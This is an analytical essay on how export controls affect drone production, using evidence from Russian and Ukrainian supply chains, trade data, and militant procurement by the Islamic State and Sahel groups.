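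Nvidia could require distributors to record each board's serial number and the buyer's name, for a few dollars a board. Investigators could then trace a board to its first buyer even if it had been resold, and a distributor whose boards kept turning up in wreckage would have to explain why. Tracing would come too late to stop the first shipment, and a used board might lead only to a student who sold it online. But of the measures proposed for these computers, record-keeping by distributors does the least harm to civilian users, and it gives Nvidia the information it needs to keep its promise to cut off offenders.

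Cheap substitutes would limit the effect of these checks. Suppose a drone costs $300 without its AI computer and $549 with a $249 Jetson. If checks doubled the price Russia paid for the Jetson, each drone would cost $798 and a fixed budget would buy 31 per cent fewer. But if an adequate Chinese board cost $350, each drone would cost $650 and the budget would buy only 16 per cent fewer. Neither price would make a noticeable difference to the cost of a cruise missile, which is many times that of any of these boards.

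## Do controls that leak still cut output? The war in Ukraine

A Jetson board in a Russian missile shows that export controls leak. Their defenders concede this but argue that leaky controls still raise prices, slow deliveries and leave the buyer with fewer or worse parts. The war in Ukraine allows two tests of that argument. Western governments have restricted sales of electronics to Russia since February 2022. China has restricted exports of drones and drone parts since 2023, which hurt Ukrainian manufacturers who relied on those imports. Russia and Ukraine both build far more drones now than when the restrictions began. The controls reduced a country's output only if it would have built even more drones without them, and nobody can observe that directly.

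### Foreign parts in Russian drones

Ukraine's military intelligence agency takes apart the Russian weapons it recovers and lists the foreign parts in a public database, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*. On 13 November 2026 the database held 6,377 components from 214 weapons. In August the totals were 5,816 and 202, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*. The increase is a poor measure of Russian imports, because it depends on how many wrecks the agency examines.

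Other Ukrainian totals measure different things. Prosecutors have catalogued more than 16,000 foreign components, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, said in July that the weapons Russia had fired at Kyiv and its region over six months contained 35,000 foreign components, according to the President of Ukraine's website. That is fewer than six for each of the roughly 6,400 drones and missiles he listed. A single long-range drone can contain a hundred or more, so he was presumably counting only certain parts.

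Examinations of single drones are more informative. The Geran is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, and the Geran-4 is a faster, jet-powered model that Russia began mass-producing this year. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that a Geran-4 Ukraine shot down in August had at least 98 foreign components, including 76 from American companies, 10 from Chinese companies and 7 from Taiwanese companies. A Geran-5, which Shumlianskyi describes as a small cruise missile, had 115 foreign components, including 81 American and 11 Chinese.

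Some of these parts were new. Chip makers often print a code for the year and week of production on their products, and *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) reports that 12 parts in the Geran-4 had readable dates. Seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. The newest were timing chips from March with the markings of CTS, an American company. Ukraine shot the drone down on 12 August, so those chips reached the battlefield less than five and a half months after they were made. Two other companies whose markings appeared on 2026 parts, Vishay and STMicroelectronics, said they had stopped shipping to Russia or operating there, but did not explain how the parts had reached the drone.

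The dates contradict the prediction that controls would leave Russia with old stock. They are weaker evidence about whether controls delayed deliveries, because the newest parts show only how long the fastest route took, and nobody knows how long the same delivery would have taken without controls.

By May 2026, according to Shumlianskyi, Chinese components made up 65 per cent of the foreign electronics that investigators identified in the older Geran-2, compared with about a tenth in the two newer models. Russian engineers may begin a design with American chips they know and replace them later, in which case Russia's dependence on American chips in the newer drones is temporary. Or the jet-powered models may need chips that have no good Chinese equivalent, in which case the dependence may last.

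### What a parts count leaves out

Researchers at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, found a similar American majority among the foreign parts in an earlier sample of Russian weapons. According to IntelliNews' *Russian technology imports at pre-war levels, tougher export controls needed*, they saw two possible explanations. Russia might be unable to replace Western parts easily, in which case tighter controls would hurt it, or it might never have needed to replace them because it could still buy them.

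A brand's nationality is also a poor guide to which government could have stopped a sale. Shumlianskyi reports that a Chinese manufacturer makes the flight computers for the Geran-4 and Geran-5 specifically for Alabuga, the Russian plant that assembles the drones, and that the computers contain Western parts. An American chip maker may have sold some of those parts to a customer in China in an ordinary sale.

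The Kyiv Independent's *How Russian drones exploit European technologies to strike Ukraine, and beyond* traces two such parts. In July 2024, ams-OSRAM, an Austrian company whose contracts prohibited military use, delivered a motion sensor to a firm in Hong Kong. The firm passed it to a company in China that ams-OSRAM regarded as the end user. Ukrainian investigators later found the sensor in a Geran-2, inside a Chinese-made device that moves the drone's control surfaces. The same drone's Chinese engine contained a spark plug that Bosch, a German company, had made and sold in China.

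The number of foreign parts can vary widely even within one drone model. The investigators found 294 foreign elements in a Geran-2 from Alabuga and 112 in one from a second Russian factory, Kupol, which relies more on Chinese-made parts. The gap may be partly because the Alabuga drone contains Russian-assembled units with many foreign chips that can be identified separately. A lower count therefore does not necessarily mean less dependence on foreign suppliers.

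A parts count also gives a diode that costs a few cents the same weight as a processor. More importantly, it cannot include the parts that Russia tried and failed to buy, or the drones Russia did not build as a result. Estimating those losses requires trade data.

### Russia's imports and what it pays

The most recent trade figures come from the Kyiv School of Economics' *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), which follows 50 types of goods, from chips to machine tools, that Western governments consider most important to Russian weapons production. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so Risinger and Hilgenstock use other countries' reported sales to Russia, which they estimate cover 97 to 98 per cent of the trade. The total value of Russia's imports of these goods has been down by more than half for an extended period, although the war has increased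 its need for them. China's share of the imports has risen from between 25 and 30 per cent before the war to between 75 and 85 per cent.

When prices rise, a fall in the value of imports understates the fall in quantity. If a country spends half as much as before and pays 25 per cent more for each item, it buys 60 per cent fewer items. The KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026), the first edition of the same study, concluded that volumes had probably fallen even more than values.

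Two exceptions to the decline matter for drones. In processors and another large category of chips, Hong Kong took over the trade that Western countries and their partners had lost. Risinger and Hilgenstock think this could mean that most of the chips still come from Western companies. Machine tools and their components are the only group of goods whose imports Russia has increased. Vlasiuk defends the ban on machine tools as a way to keep Russia from making parts itself, but Russia appears, based on trade data, to have found the tools in China at a high price.

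Prices are harder to interpret. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate the premium Russia pays over other buyers for the same category of goods. In 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300 per cent. Across all its suppliers, however, Russia's premium over the world price stayed below 50 per cent for most of the war and seems to have fallen recently.

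Both figures can be right because they use different comparisons. Suppose China sells a part to most customers for $10, while the average world price is $30. A Russian buyer who pays China $40 pays 300 per cent more than China's other customers but only 33 per cent more than the world price. Russia also buys radio and navigation goods at a discount from suppliers outside China, which lowers the overall average.

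Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim that controls caused these premiums, and some of their results depend on the method used. In 2021, Russia already paid China more than other customers did. Russian buyers may also choose better versions of a product, which customs records would show as a higher price for the same product.

In *From sanctions to price surges* (2025), Korhonen and Simola of the Bank of Finland draw a firmer conclusion. They found that the prices of sanctioned goods had risen, often drastically, even when the seller's country had imposed no sanctions, which they think strongly suggests that sanctions have limited Russia's access. China's prices to Russia rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, against 9 per cent for its other customers, according to Fortune (2025). The value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76 per cent over the same period even though the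 quantity fell by 13 per cent, because the price of each one doubled.

*Trade sanctions* uses Russian customs records to estimate the effect of the sanctions, comparing goods from countries that had banned their export with goods that remained legal, before and after the invasion. Imports of the banned goods from those countries fell by 55 per cent. Suppliers elsewhere made up part of the loss, leaving total imports of the sanctioned products 27 per cent lower through 2023. Russian firms that had depended on these imports cut their output by 14 per cent.

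This study is the best evidence here that leaky controls reduce production, because it compares affected firms and goods with similar ones that the bans did not affect. But it covers the whole economy. A government at war can send scarce chips to drone factories instead of washing machine makers, so the effect on drones could be much smaller than 14 per cent. It could also be larger, since Western governments tried hardest to stop the goods that weapons makers need.

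*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) suggests a smaller effect, because countries outside the sanctions fully replaced the lost supply of two-thirds of strategic products, compared with a third of all sanctioned products. The Bruegel researchers found that Russia's technology imports had returned to about their pre-war level, even though direct shipments from the West fell from 50.9 to 5.7 per cent of the total between 2021 and 2023. These estimates differ from the Ukrainian ones partly because they cover different goods and earlier years. Most of the estimates show that Russia paid more, but they differ on how much less it received.

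There is less evidence about component quality. Customs records do not show whether a Chinese replacement fails more often than the American chip it replaced, and investigators who photograph a part rarely test it. Any loss of quality has not stopped Russia from improving the Geran, whose newer versions fly faster and higher.

### Enforcement against Russia's suppliers

American enforcement against companies that supply Russia has been light since the start of 2025. YAC News, using a law firm's tabulation, counts six corporate penalties over exports to Russia from January 2025 to November 2026, totaling $5.6 million. In the same period BIS fined two companies, Applied Materials and Cadence, a combined $347 million over exports to China. The Justice Department disbanded the task force that had pursued Russian sanctions cases in February 2025. BIS also went more than a year without adding anyone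 to the Entity List, until it listed seven companies on 25 November 2026 for allegedly diverting advanced computing chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that its penalties had risen more than 18-fold between 2024 and 2025, but the largest fines concerned China.

The Geran-4 parts with 2026 date codes were therefore made during a period of weak enforcement by the country whose companies supplied most of the drone's parts. Stricter enforcement might have kept out some of those parts, but it could not have kept out all of them, because many of the sellers are outside American and European jurisdiction. Vlasiuk told Yurchenko that parts usually pass through three or four intermediaries in third countries. The Kyiv Independent reported that more than 20 Russian trading companies imported the German chip maker Infineon's products in 2024, without its consent, from wholesalers in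 China, Hong Kong and Turkey. Infineon forbids its distributors to resell to Russia, but that ban does not bind a wholesaler who buys from a distributor's customer.

Western governments can threaten the intermediaries with restrictions. *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, which models ways round export bans, concludes that targeted bans on third countries have done much to reduce Russia's imports of critical technology. Risinger and Hilgenstock found less effect when the United States authorised sanctions in December 2023 on foreign banks that financed Russia's military industry. The premium that Russia paid China did not rise immediately.

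China is the biggest intermediary and also the hardest to threaten. Alex Prezanti, a sanctions lawyer, told reporters that the EU could restrict exports to countries that let goods through to Russia. He said it might do so with Kyrgyzstan, but he did not expect it to with China because that would amount to a trade war.

### Drone output with and without controls

In 2022 Russia bought its first Shaheds from Iran and made none itself. By the end of 2025 it was making about 3,000 Geran-type drones a month, according to Ukrainian Air Force figures cited by the Kyiv Independent. More than 32,000 struck Ukraine that year, and Russia launched over 4,600 in the first six and a half weeks of 2026, which is consistent with that rate. In September Meduza's *Russia's new jet drones are better at evading Ukrainian air defenses* (2026) reported a "leap forward" in the mass production of long-range drones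 and cruise missiles, citing two Western newspapers. TechRadar's figure of 11,000 strike drones for August may include cheaper types, so it may not be comparable with the 3,000 Gerans.

Production on this scale shows that Western controls could not stop a large state from building drones, though they may still reduce how many it builds. The table shows the fraction of its former output that a fixed budget still buys, calculated as 1/(1 + *s*(*m* − 1)), for illustrative values of the controlled components' share of cost (*s*) and price multiple (*m*).

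| Share of cost (*s*) | Price × 1.5 | Price × 2 | Price × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 91% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 87% | 77% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 67% | 50% |

When controls triple the price of parts that make up a tenth of a drone's cost, a buyer with the same budget still gets 83 per cent as many drones, or 50 per cent as many if the parts make up half the cost.

Russia's budget was not fixed. If it spent ten times as much on drones and controls reduced what each rouble bought to 83 per cent of its previous amount, output would still grow more than eightfold. A graph of monthly production would show steep growth but not the sixth of output lost to controls. The production figures are therefore consistent with Hilgenstock's position that output would have risen faster without controls.

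The measured premiums limit how large the price effect can plausibly be. If the overall premium of less than 50 per cent applied to drone parts, *m* would be at most 1.5, and Russia would have lost between 5 and 20 per cent of its drones for the shares in the table. The 300 per cent premium on Chinese goods would give a much larger loss, but Russia paid some of that premium before the controls, and it compares Russia's prices with those paid by China's other customers, not with what Russia would otherwise have paid. Neither premium is specific to drones, and the estimate of 5 to 20 per cent is inferred from an average over 50 kinds of goods and assumes that money limited production.

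That assumption may be wrong. If Alabuga had enough money but too few workers or too little factory space, the controls would have cost Russia money without reducing its output. If a particular part was scarce, the loss could be much larger than the formula suggests, because a factory that lacks one cheap but essential chip cannot finish any drones. A factory that makes 3,000 drones a month would lose 6,000 if it went two months without such a chip, unless it had stock or could catch up later. Monthly and yearly totals show no long stoppage, though they are too coarse to reveal a short one.

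Controls on parts were also only one of the pressures on Russian industry. Western companies left Russia to protect their reputations as well as to obey the law, and Risinger and Hilgenstock do not separate the effects of these two motives. The prices Russia paid in 2022 also reflected a disrupted world chip market. Some of the rise in costs would have happened without export controls, so any estimate that attributes all of it to the controls is too high.

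### China's restrictions and Ukrainian drone makers

China's limits on drone parts are a favourable test for export controls, because Chinese factories make most of the world's small motors, batteries and cheap flight controllers. China began requiring licences to export certain drones and parts in September 2023, citing concern about prolonging the war, and has since tightened the rules.

Ukraine was badly exposed to Chinese export controls. Almost 97 per cent of its drone makers named China as a main source of imports, according to FDD (2025), an American think tank's summary of research on the industry. China supplied 97 per cent of Ukraine's drone-related imports by value in the first year of the war and still supplied 89 per cent in the first half of 2024, after the first round of Chinese controls.

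*The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says that parts still arrived despite the restrictions, but with delays, at higher cost and more often through intermediaries in third countries, as defenders of leaky controls would predict. The report relies on interviews with a dozen manufacturers, who have an interest in emphasising their difficulties, and gives no average delivery time. Finished drones seem to have been harder to replace than parts. RBC-Ukraine's *China halts Mavic drone sales* reports that Ukrainian units ran short of the Mavic, a Chinese camera drone they use for reconnaissance.

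CSIS's *Why China's UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine's Negotiating Power* describes a stronger effect. It argues that new Chinese restrictions were weakening Ukraine's ability to make drones for the front while Russia worked with China to speed up its own production. If so, part of the damage to Ukraine comes from unequal treatment. A licensing system lets officials approve one side's orders and delay the other's without changing the published rule.

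Replacing a Chinese motor with a Ukrainian one raises its price from about $70 to about $150, according to DroneXL (2026), which makes *m* about 2.1. If motors were a fifth of the cost of a drone, a fixed budget would buy 19 per cent fewer drones with Ukrainian motors. That loss depends on the assumed share, but the two prices are reported figures. If Ukrainian factories can make enough motors, a Chinese ban would raise the price of a motor to no more than about $150.

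Supply capacity may be a harder constraint than cost. Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, told the Associated Press that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60 per cent and cut production by a similar amount. On a fixed budget, a 60 per cent rise in cost would reduce output by only about 38 per cent, so a 60 per cent fall would also require a shortage of Western parts. Yakovenko did not separate the two effects, and he was estimating the results of a switch that has not happened.

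### Ukraine's move to local parts

Ukrainian companies responded by making more parts themselves. The drone maker Vyriy relied on China for nearly 90 per cent of its components three years ago, and its founder now says that 70 to 80 per cent come from Ukraine. According to customs data cited by the Associated Press, the share of imported drone parts that came directly from China fell from nearly 90 per cent at the beginning of 2024 to 28 per cent in the first eight months of 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the Chinese share of components at around 38 per cent in 2025.

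Ukraine depends on Chinese parts more than the fall in direct imports suggests. Many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were probably made in China, in the same way that many Western chips in Russian drones arrive from Hong Kong. Ukrainian factories also rely on imports for earlier stages of production. They assemble batteries from imported cells and wind motors around imported magnets. They design thermal cameras but cannot make the heat sensors or the lenses, which use germanium, an element abundant in China.

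CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine has obtained an EU exemption to buy drone components from China. Ukraine probably needed it because European factories could not supply the same parts in the same quantities.

Chinese controls were not the only cause of Ukraine's shift to local parts. Ukrainian companies had a reason to produce locally even without restrictions, because a Ukrainian factory can redesign a part in days when the battlefield changes, while a change can take months to pass through a foreign supply chain. A survey by the Snake Island Institute found manufacturers united in wanting to produce locally. Some feared that China might cut them off altogether, which can lead a company to invest in local production even if existing controls cost it little.

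Ukraine was using about 9,000 drones a day by early 2026, according to DroneXL, or more than three million a year at that rate. It could not have done so in 2023. As in Russia, higher spending and new factories more than made up for any output lost to the controls. There is also direct evidence from Ukrainian manufacturers that controls caused delays and raised costs, but those higher costs encourage local production, which weakens later controls. Local production is still expensive, and Chinese companies make comparable electronics for about half the price.

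### China's new rules for the parts Russia buys

China's latest rules, in force since 18 November 2026, could also affect Russia. Exporters now need a licence to ship certain drone engines, radio modules, speed controllers and electric motors, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). Some of the listed engines power the drones that Alabuga builds. Vlasiuk thanked China and said Ukraine had given Beijing details of the components and their manufacturers, but that the rules still did not cover some critical parts.

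Vivdych (2026), in *Licensed, not banned*, stresses that the rules allow Chinese officials to approve sales. Officials could license every engine that Alabuga orders. But if they refused, Russia would find the engines much harder to replace than Western chips were, because China now supplies about three-quarters of Russia's war-critical imports. Russia has begun to assemble engines itself, but from Chinese parts.

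Trade data from after November should help show whether Chinese officials are refusing sales. A sharp fall in shipments of the listed engines, with no matching rise in unlisted parts or in sales through neighbouring countries, would be better evidence that controls can restrict supply than anything the Western controls have produced. The same licences could also cut supply to Ukrainian manufacturers, who buy Chinese motors and radio modules.

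## Do controls matter to groups that need only a few weapons?

A price rise or late delivery that cuts a Russian or Ukrainian factory's output by thousands of drones may barely inconvenience a militant group that wants ten, or a lone attacker who wants one.

### Homemade, off-the-shelf and specialised weapons

*Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a 2024 Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) paper by O'Neill and two colleagues, sorts autonomous weapons into three tiers. Homemade weapons, which the paper calls "minimum viable product", combine commercial parts with free software. Military off-the-shelf weapons are finished products such as Israel's Harpy, a drone that attacks radars. Specialised weapons, such as the uncrewed aircraft the United States is developing to fly alongside its fighters, cost billions of dollars, and only a few states can attempt to develop them.

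Homemade weapons spread most easily because the software, hardware and knowledge are already publicly available. O’Neill and his co-authors show how little expertise image recognition takes by citing hobbyists who built cat flaps that stay locked when the cat is carrying prey, one of whom learned to code for the project. They conclude that regulating access to this tier of weapons is "likely to be impossible".

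The authors also expect these weapons to be fragile and to have little effect in small numbers. Good cameras are expensive, and smoke or camouflage can defeat them. Small groups probably can't gather enough training data for every target a weapon might meet, except in narrow circumstances. More computing power also adds weight and requires a bigger battery. A group could cause more trouble with very large numbers of drones, but the authors doubt it could buy and prepare them without attracting attention. They acknowledge that a single attack can matter far more than its size suggests, as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand did in 1914.

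Finished weapons reach militants mainly through governments. In 2006, al-Qaeda attacked the Abqaiq oil plant in Saudi Arabia with men and vehicles, and guards stopped them. In 2019, 25 drones and missiles damaged Abqaiq and a second oil site. Iranian forces reportedly helped with that attack and may have launched the weapons themselves. Controls on hobby parts do little to limit a group whose patron supplies finished weapons.

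The RUSI research ended in April 2023 and relied on published sources and three expert interviews. Parts have become cheaper since then. *On the Horizon*, a 2025 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that innovations from Ukraine keep making it easier for violent groups to attack with more drones, at higher speed and from further away. This strengthens the RUSI paper's claim that nobody can control access to homemade weapons, but weakens its claim that these weapons will have little effect.

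### How the Islamic State bought its drones

The best-documented militant drone programme belonged to the Islamic State, whose operators flew commercial quadcopters by remote control and dropped small bombs from them. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) found that the group had bought drones and components from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. At the programme's peak in spring 2017, the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. These attacks killed more than a dozen people, military officials believed, and injured many more.

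Retellings have inflated the programme's reputation. O'Neill and his co-authors repeat a report that 70 armed drones attacked Iraqi forces almost simultaneously. But General Raymond Thomas, who commanded US special operations forces, described what was probably the same episode as 70 drones over 24 hours, with 12 overhead at one point.

One buyer for the Islamic State was Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi member who had run technology companies in Britain. His network ordered drone, rocket and counter-surveillance equipment from at least nine American and Canadian companies between October 2014 and August 2015. The orders looked like hobbyists' orders to the sellers, according to Vice's *How the Islamic State Gets Its Drones*.

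*Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020), by Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, follows some of the goods to a mobile-phone shop in Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city near the Syrian border. The shop was the delivery address for aircraft equipment ordered by a British company that advertised itself as a supplier of restaurant tills. The shop had also ordered six tonnes of an industrial material that the group used in explosives. An Istanbul car-hire company paid for another of the British company's purchases. Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that the Turkish traders knew whom they were supplying.

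Many of the goods passed through a few families near the border, so police could have interrupted several supply chains at once by focusing on those families. Mike Lewis, who worked on the investigation, said that identifying the buyers sooner could have disrupted the group's supplies much earlier in the war, according to Modern Ghana's *Islamic State terrorists used Nazi technology to produce devastating weapons*. Some goods reached the group's weapons within six months of manufacture, about as fast as new American-branded chips reached Russia's Geran-4.

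### Arrests, watch-lists and flight restrictions

Turkish police arrested seven men in July 2015, including the shop's owner, after four months of surveillance. That December a coalition air strike killed Sujan in Syria. Within days police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested people connected with his companies, and American agents arrested a man in Maryland who had received more than $8,000 from the network for an attack. The man had bought no drone parts, but evidence at his trial documented the network's purchases.

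The Islamic State's bombing campaign nevertheless took off about ten months after these arrests. One explanation is that the group had other suppliers, since investigators traced nine of its captured quadcopters to sellers that Sujan's network had not used. Rassler also thinks that Sujan's early purchases were meant for countering American drones, not for bombing. The attacks declined later in 2017 as the group lost the territory and workshops its production depended on.

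Watch-lists worked badly in the Şanlıurfa case. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on two men and a company in November 2019, more than four years after the purchases and a month after the phone shop's company was dissolved. Census and identity records obtained by Conflict Armament Research suggest that the Treasury listed the wrong people, relatives (a cousin and an uncle) who had the same names as the men who ran the shop. As of December 2020, the Treasury had not listed the shop's company.

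Seller checks concentrated on explosives. In October 2015 Turkey required distributors of a common explosive ingredient to identify buyers more carefully and submit sales records to the authorities. It suspended domestic sales in June 2016 after a series of car bombings. The distributor that sold the six tonnes to the phone shop had not recorded which batch went to which customer, so it could point to that order as unusual but could not say for certain who had bought the drums found in Iraq.

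A third approach was to build restrictions into the drones. During the battle for Mosul, the coalition tried to make the whole city a no-fly zone for commercial drones. The Islamic State reportedly found ways round this, though Rassler was not sure these methods worked. Such restrictions depend on software that the manufacturer controls, so they cannot ground a homemade drone running open-source software.

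Rassler recommended spending more to keep selected dual-use goods out of conflict zones and to trace recovered equipment. The Şanlıurfa case supports both proposals. A school may have good reason to order a drone part, but an order from a phone shop beside a war zone warrants questions.

### Militant drones up to 2026

Drone attacks have since spread to groups with far less money and territory than the Islamic State had. Solano (2026) reports in *Drone Terror Rising* that JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, launched its first attack with an exploding drone in 2023. A Moroccan research centre counted more than 30 drone attacks in the Sahel between September 2023 and June 2025, 82 per cent of them in the last four months of that period. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports more than 100 cases of drone violence by JNIM in three years.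 The two counts may be based on different definitions of an attack, but both show that drones are in regular use.

These groups get their drones from shops, from the battlefield and through illegal channels, according to GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology. ADF, a magazine published by US Africa Command, blames porous borders and weak import controls. Authorities do stop some shipments. In 2024, those in Puntland, a region of Somalia, intercepted five armed commercial drones that the Houthis had sent from Yemen. In November 2026, a UN official warned that the Islamic State's Afghan branch was rebuilding and acquiring drones (Rahmati, 2026).

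By early December 2026, nobody had publicly documented a case of autonomous targeting by a non-state group, and a state was responsible for the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. An AI-generated summary in the reprint of *Drone Terror Rising* claims, without identifying a group or attack, that terrorists increasingly use AI-powered drones without operators. When the UN Security Council discussed militants' use of AI and drones in September, the announced concern was recruitment and attack planning (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026).

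A 2021 UN report said that Turkish-made Kargu drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya without an operator's control. Other experts dispute this, and it is unclear how much autonomy the Kargu has. Even if the report was right, the case would not show that militants could build such a weapon from commercial parts, because the drones were a military product used by forces allied with Libya's internationally recognised government.

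Investigators could have missed a case, because an autonomous drone may leave no operator logs or video feed behind (Small Wars Journal, 2026). But groups like the Islamic State publish videos of their new weapons, and a group with an autonomous drone would have a motive to advertise it.

### The arithmetic of a few weapons

Suppose a control blocks each attempted purchase with probability *p*, independently of the others, and each successful attempt yields one unit. A buyer who wants *n* units needs *n*/(1 − *p*) attempts on average. The table uses *p* = 0.9, which is higher than a real control is likely to achieve. The last column applies if sellers report one in 100 blocked purchases to the police.

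| Units wanted | Average attempts | Blocked purchases | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | about 9% |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | about 60% |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | practically certain |

Every buyer in the table has to make ten times as many attempts as it would without the control. For a small group, that means a few weeks of tedious work. A factory cannot make a million separate purchases, so it has to order in bulk, and sellers and licensing officers are most likely to question bulk orders. It also has to keep buying every month, which gives investigators time to find a supplier and close it down. Controls therefore hinder mass production most, as RUSI's point about large purchases also implies.

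Real purchases are not independent, which helps the small buyer. A group that finds one careless seller can order all ten units there, after perhaps ten attempts instead of 100, whereas a factory will soon exhaust that seller's stock.

Blocked purchases may still help the police if sellers report them. A report about a militant cell in Europe can end the plot, whereas one about a Russian front company in Hong Kong seldom leads to an arrest, because the buyer is out of reach. If a shop cancels a suspicious order without reporting it, the buyer is free to try another shop. EU law has required sellers of explosive ingredients to report suspicious transactions since 2014, but no equivalent rule covers drone parts.

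A rule requiring odd-looking orders to be reported to police would produce many false alarms. If one ordinary order in 1,000 looks odd, then in a market of a million orders a year, police would receive 1,000 reports about hobbyists, farmers and schools. Reports would be more useful if limited to unusual combinations, such as a large order from a company in an unrelated trade for delivery near a conflict.

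### Explosives, skill and intent

Many people who study terrorism would focus on something other than controls on drone parts, which they think add little. An unarmed drone can only film, so in their view explosives, skill and intent decide whether an attack happens.

Controls work better on explosives than on drone parts partly because a buyer of parts can safely try again after a failed purchase. Suppose controls on both stop nine attempts in ten. A buyer who can safely try 50 times has a 99.5 per cent chance of getting at least one drone part. Someone trying to buy explosives risks arrest each time and may dare to try only three times, which gives a 27 per cent chance. An equally strict control is therefore much more effective on a product that has few innocent buyers.

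Al-Shabaab in Somalia is evidence that skill matters. Lawfare reports that the group used drones to film an attack on an American base in Kenya in January 2020, but was slower than other groups to arm them and recruited engineers to improve them. It had the aircraft and plenty of experience with bombs, so a shortage of drone parts probably didn't hold it back.

But explosives and skill are not equally scarce everywhere. Militants in a war zone can capture munitions, so controls on explosives protect a peaceful country better than they protect Mali or Syria. Programming skill is also more common than the knowledge of chemistry or nuclear physics that other weapons require. O'Neill and his co-authors recall that a member of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo with a master's degree in chemistry developed the nerve agent that killed 12 people in Tokyo in 1995. A group today would find a programmer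 much more easily than a chemist with that training.

Intent to use advanced weapons is not rare either. *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (2018), a paper from the Geneva security centre GCSP, says al-Qaeda allegedly sought nuclear material in the 1990s. But militants have mostly lacked a reason to prefer autonomy. The RUSI paper argues that weapons spread when they do a job better or more cheaply than existing ones, and a remotely piloted quadcopter already does what most of these groups want. A control on small AI computers would therefore restrict a part that they do not yet need.

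ADF reports that Nigeria has deployed hand-held devices that jam the link between a drone and its operator. Jamming does not stop a drone that no longer needs the link, so if armies in the Sahel make remote piloting unreliable, the groups they are fighting will have more reason to want software that can finish an attack without an operator.

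## Would controls on use and buyers do better?

Militants, armies and farmers buy the same circuit boards, so a rule can distinguish between them only by who they are and what they intend, as end-use controls do. Bromley and Maletta's case for widening these controls depends on a seller or official being able to learn the buyer's purpose before the goods ship. That is harder with a $100 autopilot than with a spyware contract.

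### How a control reaches an unlisted part

An end-use control applies to an unlisted part if the seller knows of a restricted use or the government tells the seller about one.

American rules define knowledge broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a seller's deliberate effort not to find out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes warning signs, such as a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers, a buyer who turns down the usual installation or training, or a freight company named as the final destination. Since 2022 American agencies have added signs of diversion to Russia, including a trading company that opened after the invasion and a customer in a third country whose orders suddenly multiply. Sellers may generally take a customer's word unless they notice such a sign. If they do, they have to ask questions,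 and should hold the shipment or go to BIS if the answers don't explain it.

Several of these signs suit expensive equipment better than hobby electronics. Buyers don't expect an autopilot to come with installation and training, and a web shop that sells thousands of boards a month rarely learns what they are for. Only a distributor that handles bulk orders is likely to notice many of the signs.

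Governments can fill part of this gap by notifying firms. In August 2022 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to export two of its data-centre chips to China and Russia. The requirement took effect immediately, six weeks before BIS published a general rule, and applied regardless of what Nvidia knew about its customers. BIS also sends milder letters, naming foreign companies that have shipped goods to Russia or warning that a particular customer may have done so. Officials can use such letters to pass on what they learn from wreckage and customs records. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so the buyer can order from a competitor instead.

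Proving a violation is harder still. Suppose a German distributor sells 2,000 autopilots to a wholesaler outside the EU, and they pass through three more companies before reaching a drone factory. If autopilots were on the control list, prosecutors would mainly have to show that the autopilots were exported without a licence, as in the case against FinFisher's managers. An unlisted autopilot needs a licence only if the distributor knew its purpose or had received a notice, so without a notice, prosecutors have to prove what the distributor knew when it made the sale. The distributor may truthfully say it knew only the wholesaler.

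Investigators would have to follow the boards through all four companies. If each company independently has probability *q* of keeping usable records and handing them over, investigators can trace a part through *k* companies with probability *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. For four companies, that is 41 per cent if *q* is 0.8 and 6 per cent if *q* is 0.5. Vlasiuk estimates that parts usually reach Russia through three or four intermediaries, so many real chains would be about this long.

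American controls still apply when American goods are resold abroad, so a foreign reseller can break American law, though American police can seldom arrest the reseller. EU controls mostly end at the EU's border, so since March 2024 the EU has required exporters of certain goods to ban resale to Russia in their contracts. Contract terms are weak protection. A motion sensor from the Austrian company ams-OSRAM turned up in a Russian drone despite a clause against military use.

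### Wassenaar's version and the American one

Wassenaar's 2003 catch-all for conventional weapons applies only to destinations under an arms embargo imposed by the UN Security Council or by a regional body whose embargo the exporting state has accepted. Russia can veto any UN embargo on itself. EU members can rely on the EU's 2014 embargo, but Turkey and India have joined no embargo on Russia, so the catch-all does not require them to restrict sales of unlisted parts to the Russian army. The catch-all also covers destinations, not groups. Mali is under no UN arms embargo, so states have to rely on counter-terrorism laws to stop sales to militants there.

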